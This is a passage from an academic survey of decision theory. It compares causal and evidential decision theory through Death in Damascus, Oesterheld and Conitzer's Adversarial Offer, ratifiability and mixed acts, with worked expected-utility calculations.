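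Kment's objection to CDT comes from cases by Ahmed in which the agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine what he will do. In one case, you can raise your arm or keep it down, and either act is a bet on the proposition that the past and the laws determine that you will keep it down. If the proposition is true, raising your arm pays $10 and keeping it down pays $1. If it is false, raising your arm loses $1 and keeping it down loses $10. CDT recommends raising your arm because doing so leaves you $9 better off whether the proposition is true or false. But given determinism, you can raise your arm only if the proposition is false, so you are certain to lose $1 if you raise it and to win $1 if you keep it down.

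He proposes that an agent should evaluate each act by assuming that it is compatible with every fact his decision does not affect. If the man in Damascus is certain that those facts determine his choice, the toss is compatible with them only if he is going to make it. In that case Death has foreseen it, so the toss is worth 0, as under EDT. If he is certain that those facts do not determine his choice, the assumption adds nothing and the sealed card gives him 5 × (1 − c), as under CDT.

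A man who is unsure gets a weighted average. Suppose his credence in determinism is one half, whichever act he is going to do, and his act credences are one half for tossing and one quarter for each city. If determinism is true, the toss is compatible with the past only if he will in fact toss, so that possibility has a probability of one quarter. The possibility that his choice is open has a probability of one half. Given that one of the two obtains, there is a one-third probability that his choice is determined, and

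U(coin) = 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 2.5 ≈ 1.67

The same method gives 4 for each city.

Kment discusses an odd feature of the proposal, which is that the coin's value can drop suddenly. Suppose the man comes to think that the past gives his act a chance of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. As long as he is sure that the past leaves some chance of his doing otherwise, his coin is worth 5 × (1 − c). When he becomes certain that the past settles his act completely, the value drops to 0. Kment replies that the drop follows from his rule, because the credences it uses change just as suddenly. That explains the drop but may not make it easier to accept, since Death might be equally reliable in both situations and the man could hardly have evidence about which one he was in.

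The account is also limited for now to cases where the act and the facts it doesn't affect together determine the outcome. These include the sealed card but not a quantum coin that lands only if the man tosses it, although Kment expects that one could extend the theory to cover the coin.

### Believing wrongly that one is unpredictable

So far the man has known what Death can foresee. Suppose instead that he thinks his number generator is a quantum device, but it is an ordinary program and Death has the seed. If he follows EDT, he values the toss at 5 and each city at 0, so he would pay almost half the value of his life to use the generator, and then die anyway. A follower of CDT with the same false belief refuses to pay, and dies without spending anything. Neither reasons badly from his beliefs, but the follower of EDT loses more because his theory leads him to pay for unpredictability that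 he only thinks he has.

The discussion of Armstrong's blog post *ACDT* (2020) concerns a similar mistake in a game that an agent can play again and again or leave. In each round the agent says "zero" or "one". It gains 3 if its answer differs from the one a nearly perfect predictor expected, and loses 1 if the two are the same. A summary written for a research newsletter described an agent that believes it has access to unpredictable randomness. It calculates that a random answer is worth

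0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1

and so it keeps playing and keeps losing.

Armstrong replied that a follower of CDT is in a worse position than that, because it doesn't try to randomise. It treats the prediction as unconnected with its own answer, so it gives whichever answer it thinks the predictor was less likely to expect, and says "zero" if both seem equally likely. Such an agent is deterministic and would see no use for a source of randomness.

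The arithmetic supports him. If z is the agent's credence that the predictor expected "zero",

U(zero) = 3 × (1 − z) − z = 3 − 4z

U(one) = 3z − (1 − z) = 4z − 1

These add up to 2, so one of them is always at least 1, while leaving is worth 0. V is close to −1 for both answers, so EDT recommends leaving at once. The agent in the newsletter's summary has a false belief that experience should correct. If its answers were random, it would lose twenty rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts. Armstrong's agent can know that it will lose the next round and still calculate that one of the answers is worth at least 1. Another comment defended the simpler diagnosis, arguing that an agent that cannot learn a true fact will do badly wherever that fact matters. But the two agents need different remedies, because better information about its random device would not make Armstrong's agent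 leave.

Armstrong's remedy, which he calls ACDT, changes what the agent can learn. The agent still calculates as CDT does, but it also considers causal diagrams in which its decision affects other things, including earlier predictions, and it adopts whichever diagram best fits its experience. After a few rounds it concludes that its answer affects the prediction, and leaves. Armstrong takes no position on what the added links represent. A defender of CDT will say that some of them are false, since the predictor had finished before the agent chose, and so the agent is making money by being wrong about what causes what.

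Experience can teach an ACDT agent to reject links that don't help. When it receives the letter about termites, it may at first consider that paying could affect whether the house is infested. Enough similar letters would teach it that paying makes no difference to the termites, and it would then refuse to pay, as a CDT agent does. Armstrong admits that this learning is slow and may take many examples. The man in Damascus meets Death once, so he would have to learn from what happened to other people. As an ACDT agent, he would not assume that their fate is evidence about his own, and would have to learn that as well.

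## A predictor who penalises random choice

Armstrong's agent keeps playing because at least one of its two answers always looks profitable. In what Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer, the seller of the two $1 boxes uses the same feature of CDT to make money from a single customer. The buyer may take at most one box, red or blue. She has already put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, so both contain $3 if she predicted that he would buy neither. She and the buyer agree that her prediction is 75% likely to be right. Suppose for now that she can predict the result of any random device he might use.

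If he buys the red box, there is a 25% chance that she predicted something else. Whether she expected him to buy the blue box or to buy nothing, she will have filled the red one. Therefore

V(red) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

and V(blue) is the same. Buying nothing is worth 0, so EDT recommends walking away. Over 100 sales, the seller takes in $100 and gives back about $75.

CDT uses the buyer's credences before he conditions on his purchase. Let p1 be his credence that she predicted red, p2 that she predicted blue, and p0 that she predicted no purchase. Then

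U(red) = 3 × (p0 + p2) − 1

U(blue) = 3 × (p0 + p1) − 1

The probabilities in brackets add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them is one half or more. The better box therefore has a U of at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.50, and CDT recommends buying it. If he thinks she predicted red with probability 0.6 and blue with probability 0.4, the red box has a U of 0.20 and the blue box has a U of 0.80, so he buys the blue one. Once he has paid, he can infer from his purchase what she probably predicted, and he agrees with her that the box is worth only 75 cents.

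Spencer and Wells had already described a similar predictor, the Frustrater, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. The agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. If the Frustrater predicted that the agent would take a particular box, the other box contains all $100. If it predicted the envelope, each box contains $50. The better box has a U of at least 50, but people who take a box nearly always find it empty. Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope, and count the case as a counterexample to maximising U. They still defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer can reject CDT's advice about the Frustrater.

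In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT ends up poorer than a one-boxer, but he won't pay more than $1,000 to take part if he realises that the opaque box will be empty. In the Adversarial Offer, he chooses to buy and loses money that he could have kept, which gives the seller a reason to seek him out.

A defender of CDT can reply that walking away looks like a mistake too. The seller has probably foreseen this and filled both boxes, so walking away probably means passing up a profit of $2. But the evidentialist will answer that people who walk away keep their money, while people who try to collect the $2 lose 25 cents on average.

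### What a coin does for the buyer

Suppose the buyer has a fair coin whose result the seller can't foresee, and "the toss" means buying whichever box the coin picks. If she has filled one box, he finds the money half the time and gains $0.50 on average, and if she has filled both, he gains $2. So V(toss) is at least 0.50, and EDT recommends the toss. The seller then loses at least $0.50 per sale on average.

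The causal value of the toss is the average of the values of the two boxes:

U(toss) = 1.5 × (1 + p0) − 1

Under CDT, the toss is also worth at least $0.50, but never more than the better box. When the boxes are equally good, a follower of CDT may toss the coin or choose in alphabetical order. If he chooses alphabetically, the seller can predict him as easily as before. She can also break the tie by always putting an extra cent in the red box. If he then thinks she was equally likely to predict either box, the red box is worth half a cent more than the toss, so CDT recommends taking the red box.

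The remaining buyers do toss a coin when the boxes are tied, and their credences somehow adjust to restore the tie when the seller adds a cent. The original offer does not reliably make money from them, so the seller needs a way to discourage tossing. Spencer and Wells faced the same difficulty, because an unforeseeable coin toss between the Frustrater's boxes would be worth $50, more than the envelope. In a passage Neal quotes, they solve it by supposing that the agent cannot randomise, or that the Frustrater is very good at detecting randomisation and punishes it severely.

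### Leaving the boxes empty for a predicted toss

The seller could penalise randomising with a rule like Nozick's for Newcomb's problem, leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that she can do this even if she can't foresee how the coin will land, since the decision to use a coin should be as predictable as any other.

Suppose she foresees a toss 75% of the time. When she does, the buyer pays for an empty box and loses $1. When she doesn't, his result depends on what she predicted instead. If she predicted a particular box, the other one is full and he gains $0.50 on average. If she predicted no purchase, both are full and he gains $2. V(toss) therefore lies between

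0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0.50 = −0.625

and

0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25

Buying a box without tossing the coin is no better than before, and it can be worse because the predictor may have mistaken the agent for someone who tosses. EDT recommends buying nothing.

Under CDT, the buyer now also needs a credence r that she predicted a toss, and p0, p1, p2 and r add up to 1. Each box is full only if she predicted no purchase or the purchase of the other box, so the average of their values is

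U(toss) = 1.5 × (1 − r + p0) − 1

The penalty lowers U only to the extent that the agent thinks the predictor has already imposed it. In the table, the predictor is right 75% of the time and her mistakes are spread evenly over the other three predictions, which makes V(toss) −0.50.

| What he expects to do | r | p0 | U(toss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly toss | 0.75 | 0.083 | −0.50 |
| Equally likely to buy red or blue, without the coin | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.50 |
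| Certainly buy nothing | 0.083 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that this penalty could lead a follower of CDT to refuse the offer and keep his dollar. The original offer tempted him because he knew that at least one box contained money, but he may now think both are probably empty. CDT can recommend refusing only if r is at least one third, because otherwise at least one box has a positive U.

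The seller can't rely on selling to this buyer, but the buyer's reason for refusing weakens as he becomes more confident that he will refuse. If he expects to toss the coin, he has good reason to think the boxes are empty, so he decides to walk away. But once he expects to walk away, he has good reason to think both boxes are full. Buying one then looks profitable, with or without the coin, as the bottom row of the table shows.

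### Emptying the boxes when she sees a toss

Alternatively, the seller can fill the boxes according to her prediction of which box, if any, the buyer will buy, and take the money out again if she sees him toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine a future seller who can detect the brain activity of someone reciting "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe".

The toss now causes her to empty the boxes. If she always notices the toss, its U and V are both −1. A device that buys a box half the time and otherwise walks away would be worth −0.50, because the buyer loses his dollar only when he buys. Nothing changes for a buyer who doesn't randomise. The better box still has a U of at least 0.50, so CDT recommends buying it, and the seller again gains 25 cents on average.

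| | No penalty | Boxes empty if she predicted a toss | Boxes emptied if she sees a toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(toss) | At least 0.50 | −0.625 to −0.25 | −1 |
| U(toss) | 1.5 × (1 + p0) − 1 | 1.5 × (1 − r + p0) − 1 | −1 |
| V(one box) | −0.25 | −1 to −0.25 | −0.25 |
| U(better box) | At least 0.50 | At least U(toss) | At least 0.50 |

She doesn't need to be a good observer. If she notices a toss with probability s,

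U(toss) = 1.5 × (1 − s) × (1 + p0) − 1

If p0 is zero, a 1% chance of being noticed lowers the value of the toss from $0.50 to $0.485, while the better box is worth at least $0.50. An agent who follows CDT tosses only when the toss is as good as either box, so any risk of detection stops him.

A buyer who thinks the boxes are equally good must still pick one. If he follows a habit or rule, the seller can exploit it. If he randomises in a way that she notices, he pays a dollar for an empty box. He beats her only if she can neither predict his choice nor detect that it is random, in which case she would be right only half the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to consider detecting a random choice less realistic than predicting a deterministic one. That is plausible if the buyer tosses a coin in front of her, but less so if he chooses on a whim that he himself doesn't recognise as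 random.

### Raising the prize

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another scheme that doesn't require watching the buyer. The seller leaves the boxes empty if she predicted a toss, but otherwise she offers a larger prize to a buyer who thinks they are probably empty. If the prize is X, the better box has a U of at least

X × (1 − r)/2 − 1

which is positive whenever X is more than 2/(1 − r). For a buyer whose r is 0.4, a prize of $3.60 is enough, since the better box is then worth at least 8 cents to him. If he buys it without tossing, it contains the money at most 25% of the time, so it costs her at most 90 cents on average and she makes a profit.

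The scheme has a limit, however. Suppose the buyer is certain that he will toss and, correctly, thinks there is a 75% chance that she foresaw it. Suppose also that when she fails to foresee a toss, she always predicts a particular box. The prize must then be more than $8. If it is $8.40, he finds it one time in eight, so the toss is worth

0.125 × 8.40 − 1 = 0.05

This is both U and V, because the two are equal for an act the agent is certain he will do. The seller therefore loses 5 cents on average. She can profit from such a buyer only if she is more accurate than he believes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's claim that every follower of CDT is exploitable, even one who has a coin, therefore depends mainly on the penalty for a toss the seller observes.

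### Could a real buyer be this predictable?

A seller who is right only 55% of the time can still profit by adjusting the prize. If her accuracy is 1/2 + ε, any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) tempts the buyer and still makes the seller money. So a defender of CDT who says that nobody could predict its followers well enough must claim that they are completely unpredictable.

Neal argues that a careful follower of CDT might be unpredictable. His example is Newcomb insurance, a variant of Newcomb's problem that Ahmed discusses, in which the participant chooses one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Neal imagines a screen showing the participant's current choice and a button that switches it. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but the participant doesn't know exactly when the choice on the screen will become final. Whichever choice is on the screen, CDT soon makes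 the other look better, so he keeps pressing the button. The result depends on when he last presses it, and thinking about dinner or fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair could change that. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts could predict the result with even modest accuracy. Prohibiting randomisation in such a problem would then amount to prohibiting CDT.

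Neal leaves open whether the same is true of the Adversarial Offer. It seems to be true for a buyer who keeps deliberating until the last moment. While the screen shows the red box, he grows more confident that the seller expected him to buy red, so he switches to blue, and then the same thing happens in reverse. If she can't predict when he will stop, she is right half the time and loses 50 cents per sale.

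This defends one kind of buyer, but another might calculate U once, buy the better box and leave. Oesterheld and Conitzer aim their argument at orthodox CDT, which they think allows this. Neal's argument is also less useful against a seller who penalises randomising. She only has to predict that the buyer will keep pressing the button, for the reasons Neal gives, and doesn't need to predict which box will be on the screen at the end.

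### Is the offer unfair or irrelevant?

A defender might also object that the penalties are unfair because the seller is punishing the buyer for how he decides, much as Lu's demon would. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that any decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people for using the rival. But the losers in such a problem have no option that would protect them, whereas the buyer can always refuse the offer and keep his dollar, whatever theory he believes. The seller would not penalise a follower of CDT for refusing.

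The objection is stronger against some penalties than others. Tossing a coin at the counter is something the buyer does, just as pointing to the red box is, so it's not obviously unfair for the seller to react to it. A seller who scans the buyer's brain for a counting rhyme is closer to penalising a way of thinking. But both penalties have a motivation, which Neal thinks Nozick's rule lacks. Every unpunished toss costs the seller at least 50 cents on average, so she has an ordinary commercial reason to discourage it.

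Others may object that the offer is irrelevant because CDT was never meant for cases like this. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They say there is little to reply, but they doubt that many decision theorists will find the objection attractive. The offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages. And if predictable agents are outside CDT's scope, we still need a theory for them, for instance for computer programs whose code other people can read.

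The Adversarial Offer is harder than Newcomb's problem to dismiss as too improbable to matter, because anyone who can predict followers of CDT slightly better than chance would profit from making it. Newcomb's problem requires someone willing to give away a million dollars, which nobody has much reason to do.

### Paying to avoid the offer

An expected loss may not persuade a defender of CDT, since the dispute is partly about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore construct a Dutch book, a set of offers that together guarantee a loss for anyone who accepts them. If the seller were always right, the Adversarial Offer would already be a Dutch book. Because the seller is right only 75% of the time, they add an earlier choice to make the loss certain.

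She makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict how he will respond, and he can't commit on Monday to any particular choice on Tuesday. He could keep all his money by refusing both offers.

If he follows CDT, he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which. He treats that purchase like any other future event, so he gives the box a 0.25 probability of being full and expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 is cheaper, so he pays. He would pay even if he followed EDT on Monday, as long as he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday, so the problem comes from what CDT recommends on Tuesday. The seller would prefer him to refuse on Monday, because she expects to make 5 cents more from the boxes.

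A follower of CDT may answer that his theory often has good reason to give different advice at different times. He would pay to commit himself to one box before Newcomb's predictor examines him, but he takes both once she has filled them. EDT's advice can change too. If both boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT would pay for the same commitment before seeing the contents but would take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both changes because each follows a relevant event. In the first case the agent has lost his influence over the prediction, and in the second he has learned its result. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing about the boxes. CDT's advice changes only because a choice that was in the future on Monday is in the present on Tuesday.

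One repair is to follow the plan on Tuesday that CDT would have committed to on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. Planning to refuse both offers is better than planning to pay the $0.20, so the buyer avoids the Dutch book. But the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, and the plan with the highest U at that point is still to buy one of the boxes. The buyer therefore replaces a certain loss of $0.20 with an expected loss of $0.25. It is also unclear what he should do if his wife makes Monday's decision for him. If she shares his beliefs, his bank account and his attachment to ordinary CDT, she will pay the $0.20 to stop him from buying a box.

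In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the claim about Tuesday. He thinks Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of CDT evaluates the options by the credences the buyer has before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version that requires an act to maximise expected utility at the time of choice. On this version, the buyer can't rationally choose the red box, the blue box or neither, because choosing any of these options makes another look better. He should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes an expected profit, so he has no reason to pay on Monday. He also does better than a follower of EDT who walks away.

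Schwarz says that if she can foresee how it will end, the problem has no stable solution. Perhaps walking away is still better than buying a box, as it intuitively seems, in which case there is no loss to explain. Or perhaps no option is either permitted or forbidden. Paying $0.20 on Monday could then be sensible for someone who knows he is inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday, just as it might be sensible for a gambler to pay a friend to keep him out of a casino. Schwarz isn't sure how bad this result would be, but he denies that CDT would have permitted the sure loss.

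His reply succeeds against the sequential offer without penalties if indecision is as hard to predict as a coin toss. But a seller who leaves the boxes empty when she predicts indecision removes the profit, and the buyer again has no stable choice. Most people will think walking away is the best of his unstable options. If he agrees, he needs a reason other than causal expected utility, which is higher for buying a box once he expects to walk away.

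### A pessimistic buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different change that would supply such a reason. The buyer may have no good basis for precise credences about the boxes. He could instead consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its expected value on the distribution that is worst for it. Suppose that on one distribution the red box has a 90% chance of being empty and the blue box a 10% chance, and that on another these figures are reversed. Each box is then worth 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70 on its worst distribution. Walking away is worth $0 on both, so he walks away. In Newcomb's problem, he still takes both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more on every distribution.

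Pessimism also gives him a reason to randomise. If he has an unforeseeable coin and the seller imposes no penalty, the toss is worth $0.50 on both distributions, and he strictly prefers it to either box and to walking away. If he were equally unsure about where Death is, he would also buy the coin from Ahmed's merchant for a fee of 0.1, because the worst-case value would be 4.9 for the coin and 1 for each city. He walks away if the seller empties the boxes when she sees a toss, or if she penalises predicted tosses and one of his distributions makes it likely enough that she predicted one.

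The pessimist therefore avoids the seller's trap without giving up two-boxing, but his pessimism is a disadvantage in ordinary gambles. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Two tickets cost $1 each; one pays $3 if the next ball is red, and the other pays $3 if it is black. Some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets like these. Seamus Bradley, whom Oesterheld and Conitzer cite, denies that this applies to someone with imprecise probabilities. If the pessimist considers a 10% chance possible for each colour and has no coin to randomise with, he refuses both tickets, even though nobody has predicted his choice or arranged the balls against him.

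## Whether a random choice can be stable

The buyer at the seller's counter and the man in Damascus share a difficulty. When either of them settles on an act, his own decision becomes evidence against it. A ratifiable act doesn't have this defect. The idea is Richard Jeffrey's, and Harper gives it a causal definition. Write U_A(B) for the causal expected utility of an act B, calculated with the credences the agent has on the supposition that he has chosen A:

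U_A(B) = Σ P(K given A) × u(B,K)

Then A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as high as U_A(B) for every alternative B.

If an agent in Newcomb's problem supposes that he has chosen one box, he values taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 991,000, so taking one box is not ratifiable. If he supposes that he has chosen both boxes, he values taking one box at 10,000 and taking both at 11,000, so taking both is ratifiable.

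Harper's rule is that an agent with any ratifiable acts should choose the one with the highest U by his present credences. The rule can conflict with ordinary CDT, because the act with the highest U overall may be unratifiable. Harper accepts the conflict because an agent who commits to an unratifiable act gets evidence that the commitment was irrational. If no act is ratifiable, he regards the case as pathological and is content for the theory to recommend nothing.

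### An even chance in Damascus

Harper treats Death in Damascus as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Dying is worth −100 to the man and surviving is worth 0. Neither city is a ratifiable choice, but choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees him an expected utility of −50 wherever Death goes.

Now suppose that staying would let the man visit his mother, which adds 5 whether he lives or dies. Damascus is worth −95 if Death is there and 5 if not. The fair coin gives him

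0.5 × (−95) + 0.5 × 0 = −47.5

if Death is in Damascus, and

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−100) = −47.5

if Death is in Aleppo. EDT recommends staying outright, because he will almost certainly die in either city and may as well see his mother first. Reed Richter took this as a clear advantage of EDT.

The guarantee of −47.5 does not by itself make the fair coin ratifiable. Suppose the man thinks that Death, having foreseen a fair coin, is equally likely to be in either city. Staying is then worth −45, which is better than tossing the coin. The two cities are equally good choices only if he gives Death a probability of 0.525 of being in Damascus. Harper's fair coin is therefore ratifiable if Death responds to it with those odds, as he would in the equilibrium of the game. But if Death's odds match the man's own, the ratifiable mixture is to stay with probability 0.525, and a deliberator would settle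 there rather than at Harper's value of one half.

### Deliberating to a standstill

Brian Skyrms modelled how an agent might arrive at such a mixture without setting out to randomise. At each stage the agent calculates U for every pure act, and then the value of his present state of indecision, which Skyrms takes to be the average of those figures weighted by his act credences. He raises his credence in acts that are better than this average, revises his opinion about the predictor accordingly, and calculates again. One of Skyrms's rules, which Harper quotes, is

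new P(A) = (k × P(A) + gain of A) / (k + sum of all gains)

The gain of A is the amount by which U(A) exceeds the average, or zero if it doesn't. The number k measures caution, and a higher k makes the agent change his mind more slowly.

This example returns to the original story, with survival worth 10, death worth 0 and a Death who is practically certain to be right. If the man starts with a credence of 0.4 in going to Aleppo and k is 10, the first few stages are as follows.

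| Stage | Credence in going to Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Value of indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 5.36 | 4.64 | 4.97 |
| 2 | 0.484 | 5.16 | 4.84 | 4.99 |
| 3 | 0.492 | 5.08 | 4.92 | 5.00 |

His credence approaches one half and stays there. Harper describes all of Skyrms's schemes as ending at this point, but this requires the agent to be cautious enough. With k at 1, the man's credence in Aleppo would jump from 0.4 to 0.73, fall back to 0.17 and keep swinging. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) describes a continuous version that avoids these swings. The credence changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the two expected utilities, so it slows down as they get closer.

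The credence at which the traveller's deliberation settles depends on the payoffs. Khan subtracts 1 from her payoff if she flees. If that deduction applies whether or not she survives, the two cities have equal expected utility when she thinks the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. With a 99% reliable Death, this happens when her credence in fleeing is about 0.449. Khan's figure of 0.474 is about right if the deduction applies only when she survives.

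Skyrms holds that an agent at the resting point is undecided, because only pure acts are available. Khan notes that Joyce allows an agent with a suitable randomising device to choose the corresponding mixed act. On Harper's view, the man in Damascus may not need a separate device, because reasoning his way to this point has made him a randomising device himself.

### When Death foresees the weights or the result

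Whether the fair coin is ratifiable depends on which of its features Death foresees. The table gives values supposing that the man has chosen a free mixed act. It assumes that Death goes to the city where the man is more likely to be if he foresees the weights, and that he is equally likely to be in either city if he foresees a fair coin or knows only that there will be a toss.

| What Death foresees | Value of the mixed act | Value of the better city | Ratifiable mixed acts |
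|---|---|---|---|
| Only the toss | 5 | 5 | All |
| The weights | 5 if they are equal, less if not | 5 if they are equal, 10 if not | The fair coin |
| The result | 0 | At least 5 | None |

In the middle row, a man who has chosen the fair coin has nothing to gain by changing his mind. He is still indifferent between the cities after it lands, since seeing heads tells him nothing about the appointment book. This holds only if the coin is free. If it costs d, using it is worth 5 − d while going to either city is worth 5, so the merchant's coin is never ratifiable.

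In the bottom row, a man who is certain to toss the coin will definitely die. But one of the cities is still worth at least 5, so he has a reason to abandon any mixed act he chooses.

Harper assumes that Death cannot foresee the result of the random choice. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, thinks this misses the point of the story, which is that nobody can cheat Death. Someone who could hide the result from Death could always secure an even chance of escape. Gibbard and Harper's story is compatible with either assumption, but a defence of CDT that relies on Harper's assumption does not cover every reliable predictor.

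An example of Richter's shows how much can depend on this. You and a partner each choose left or right. You both gain 10 if you both choose left and 100 if you choose differently, and you both lose 1,000 if you both choose right. You expect your partner to do whatever you do. Richter thinks you should choose left, but left is not ratifiable, because on the supposition that you both choose it you would gain 100 by switching. Harper recommends choosing left with probability 0.9244, on the assumption that your partner will independently use the same weights. The mixture is then ratifiable and worth 16.8. An evidential reasoner who can mix gets the same answer, because

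V = 10w² + 200w(1 − w) − 1,000(1 − w)²

is also highest when w, the probability of left, is 0.9244. But if your partner's choice will match the result of your device, the mixture pays 10 about 92% of the time and −1,000 the rest of the time, for an average of about −66. EDT then recommends left, and nothing is ratifiable.

### Arntzenius and the averaging mistake

Frank Arntzenius wanted to keep CDT and satisfy what he called Piaf's maxim, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He adopted Skyrms's model of deliberation and proposed that the agent make the mixed decision whose weights match her credences when deliberation comes to rest.

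Plommer objects that this proposal miscalculates the expected utility of mixed decisions when the predictor foresees the result of the randomising device. It assumes that a mixed act is worth the average of the values of its component acts, which is true only if the device's result is independent of the predictor's forecast. In Plommer's example, an animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and a fair coin has settled whether they are both cats or both dogs. A friend offers you a $100 bet on Tim's species. You must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that he is a cat if Tom is a dog. Each bet would be fair on its own, so the average of their expected values is zero. But you are certain to lose $100, because the same coin determines both your bet and Tim's species, and you always bet on the wrong one.

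In Plommer's main example, a game-show host has put $100 in one of two boxes, choosing the one he foresaw the contestant would not open. Box A also contains a $10 bonus. Arntzenius's theory recommends opening box A with probability 11/20, since at that probability each box is worth $55. But if the host foresees the result of the randomisation, the contestant never finds the $100, so the mixture is worth 11/20 × $10 = $5.50. The supposed equilibrium is therefore worth $49.50 less than opening either box outright.

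A defender might object that the contestant is wrongly combining a causal calculation with the news that she will lose. Plommer answers that, on the relevant supposition, the contestant is certain that she will use the device and that she won't get the $100. She must then also be certain that if she used it, she wouldn't get the $100. This requires no backtracking, since the antecedent is true.

The argument extends to imperfect predictors. Let M be a mixed act that selects A with probability p and B otherwise, and suppose that doing A is equally good evidence about the prediction whether or not the agent used M to select it. Then

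U_M(M) = p × U_A(A) + (1 − p) × U_B(B)

U_M(A) = p × U_A(A) + (1 − p) × U_B(A)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

U_M(M) − U_M(A) = (1 − p) × (U_B(B) − U_B(A))

If B is unratifiable because A beats it, the right-hand side is negative, so the agent would prefer A to M. So if two pure acts are both unratifiable, every mixture of them is too. For example, suppose Death is right 75% of the time about both tosses and direct choices. On the supposition that the man has chosen to toss a fair coin, the toss is worth 2.5 and each city is worth 5.

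Changing the weights doesn't make his choice stable. In one example, a spinner sends the man to Aleppo if the pointer stops below a number he has chosen on a dial from 0 to 1. He has chosen 0.5, and Death has foreseen the city. Moving the number to 0.6 would change his destination, and so let him escape, only if the pointer stopped between 0.5 and 0.6. The probability of that is 0.1, which gives the new setting an expected value of 1, compared with 0 for the old one. Moving the number to 0 or 1 would be better still, with an expected value of 5. Plommer proves a general version of this result, assuming that raising an act's weight never stops the device from selecting it.

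The mistake affects some of David Wallace's work as well. Wallace correctly analysed predictors who foresee only weights, according to Plommer, but applied the same method to a case by Andy Egan in which the evidence comes from the act itself. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He gains 10 by pressing it if he isn't one and loses 100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he doesn't. The two acts tie when he has a credence of 1/22 in pressing. But if pressing as a result of a mixed act is just as strong evidence of psychopathy, the mixture is worth

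1/22 × (0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10) ≈ −4.3

and either pure act would be better.

A natural objection is that a die's result could not be correlated with Paul's mental health. Plommer replies that pressing the button would then no longer be evidence of psychopathy, contrary to the story. This reply is too quick, because pressing the button because one wants to may be strong evidence of psychopathy even if pressing it because a die came up six is not. Plommer can stipulate a device whose result is correlated with Paul's condition, and in Damascus a predictor who foresees the results supplies the corresponding correlation. But the result of an ordinary die would not be correlated with Paul's condition.

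### When choosing the coin is no evidence

Using an uncorrelated device doesn't automatically make a mixed act stable either. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, points out that a mixed act need not change the probabilities of the states, and that when it doesn't, it is usually unratifiable for a different reason.

He takes another example from Egan. You can shoot a tyrannical king or refrain. A brain lesion makes people's hands tremble but also gives many of them the nerve to shoot. If you shoot and have the lesion, you will miss and the king will have you tortured, which is worth −10. If you shoot and don't have it, you will kill him and begin a golden age, which is worth 10. Refraining is worth 0. In your population, 30% of people have the lesion. Of these, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of the others.

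Your initial credence in having the lesion is 0.3, so

U(shoot) = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4

Neither act is ratifiable, because supposing that you shoot raises this credence to 0.75 and makes shooting worth −5, while supposing that you refrain lowers it to 0.125 and makes shooting worth 7.5.

Now suppose you let a coin decide, and choosing the coin is no evidence about the lesion. Your credence remains 0.3, so shooting is still worth 4, refraining 0 and the coin 2. You would prefer to shoot outright. The mixture fails in this case because choosing it doesn't change your opinions, which already favour shooting. Similarly, if the man in Damascus thinks that Death would be there with probability 0.6 if he foresaw a toss, Aleppo is worth 6 to the man and the fair coin 5, even though Death cannot foresee the result and the coin is free.

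Joyce concludes that mixed acts are not a general remedy, and defends CDT differently. On his view, CDT tells an agent how to evaluate acts at each moment, but does not always tell him to act on that evaluation. The agent should first take into account all the freely available evidence about what his acts would cause, including evidence about what he is likely to do. He should also be able to believe that he will choose an act that maximises U. An agent who initially thinks that shooting is the better act but that he will probably refrain fails the second condition. He can meet both conditions only when the acts tie, which happens when his credence that he has the lesion is one half.

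The tie doesn't determine how inclined he should be to shoot. If he keeps fixed the probability of having the lesion given each act, his credence in shooting ends up at 0.6. If he instead keeps fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, it ends up at 0.4. Joyce leans towards the second method for this example, but has no principled argument against the first. So even an agent who wanted to turn his final credences into a mixed act would need to decide which statistics his deliberation can alter.

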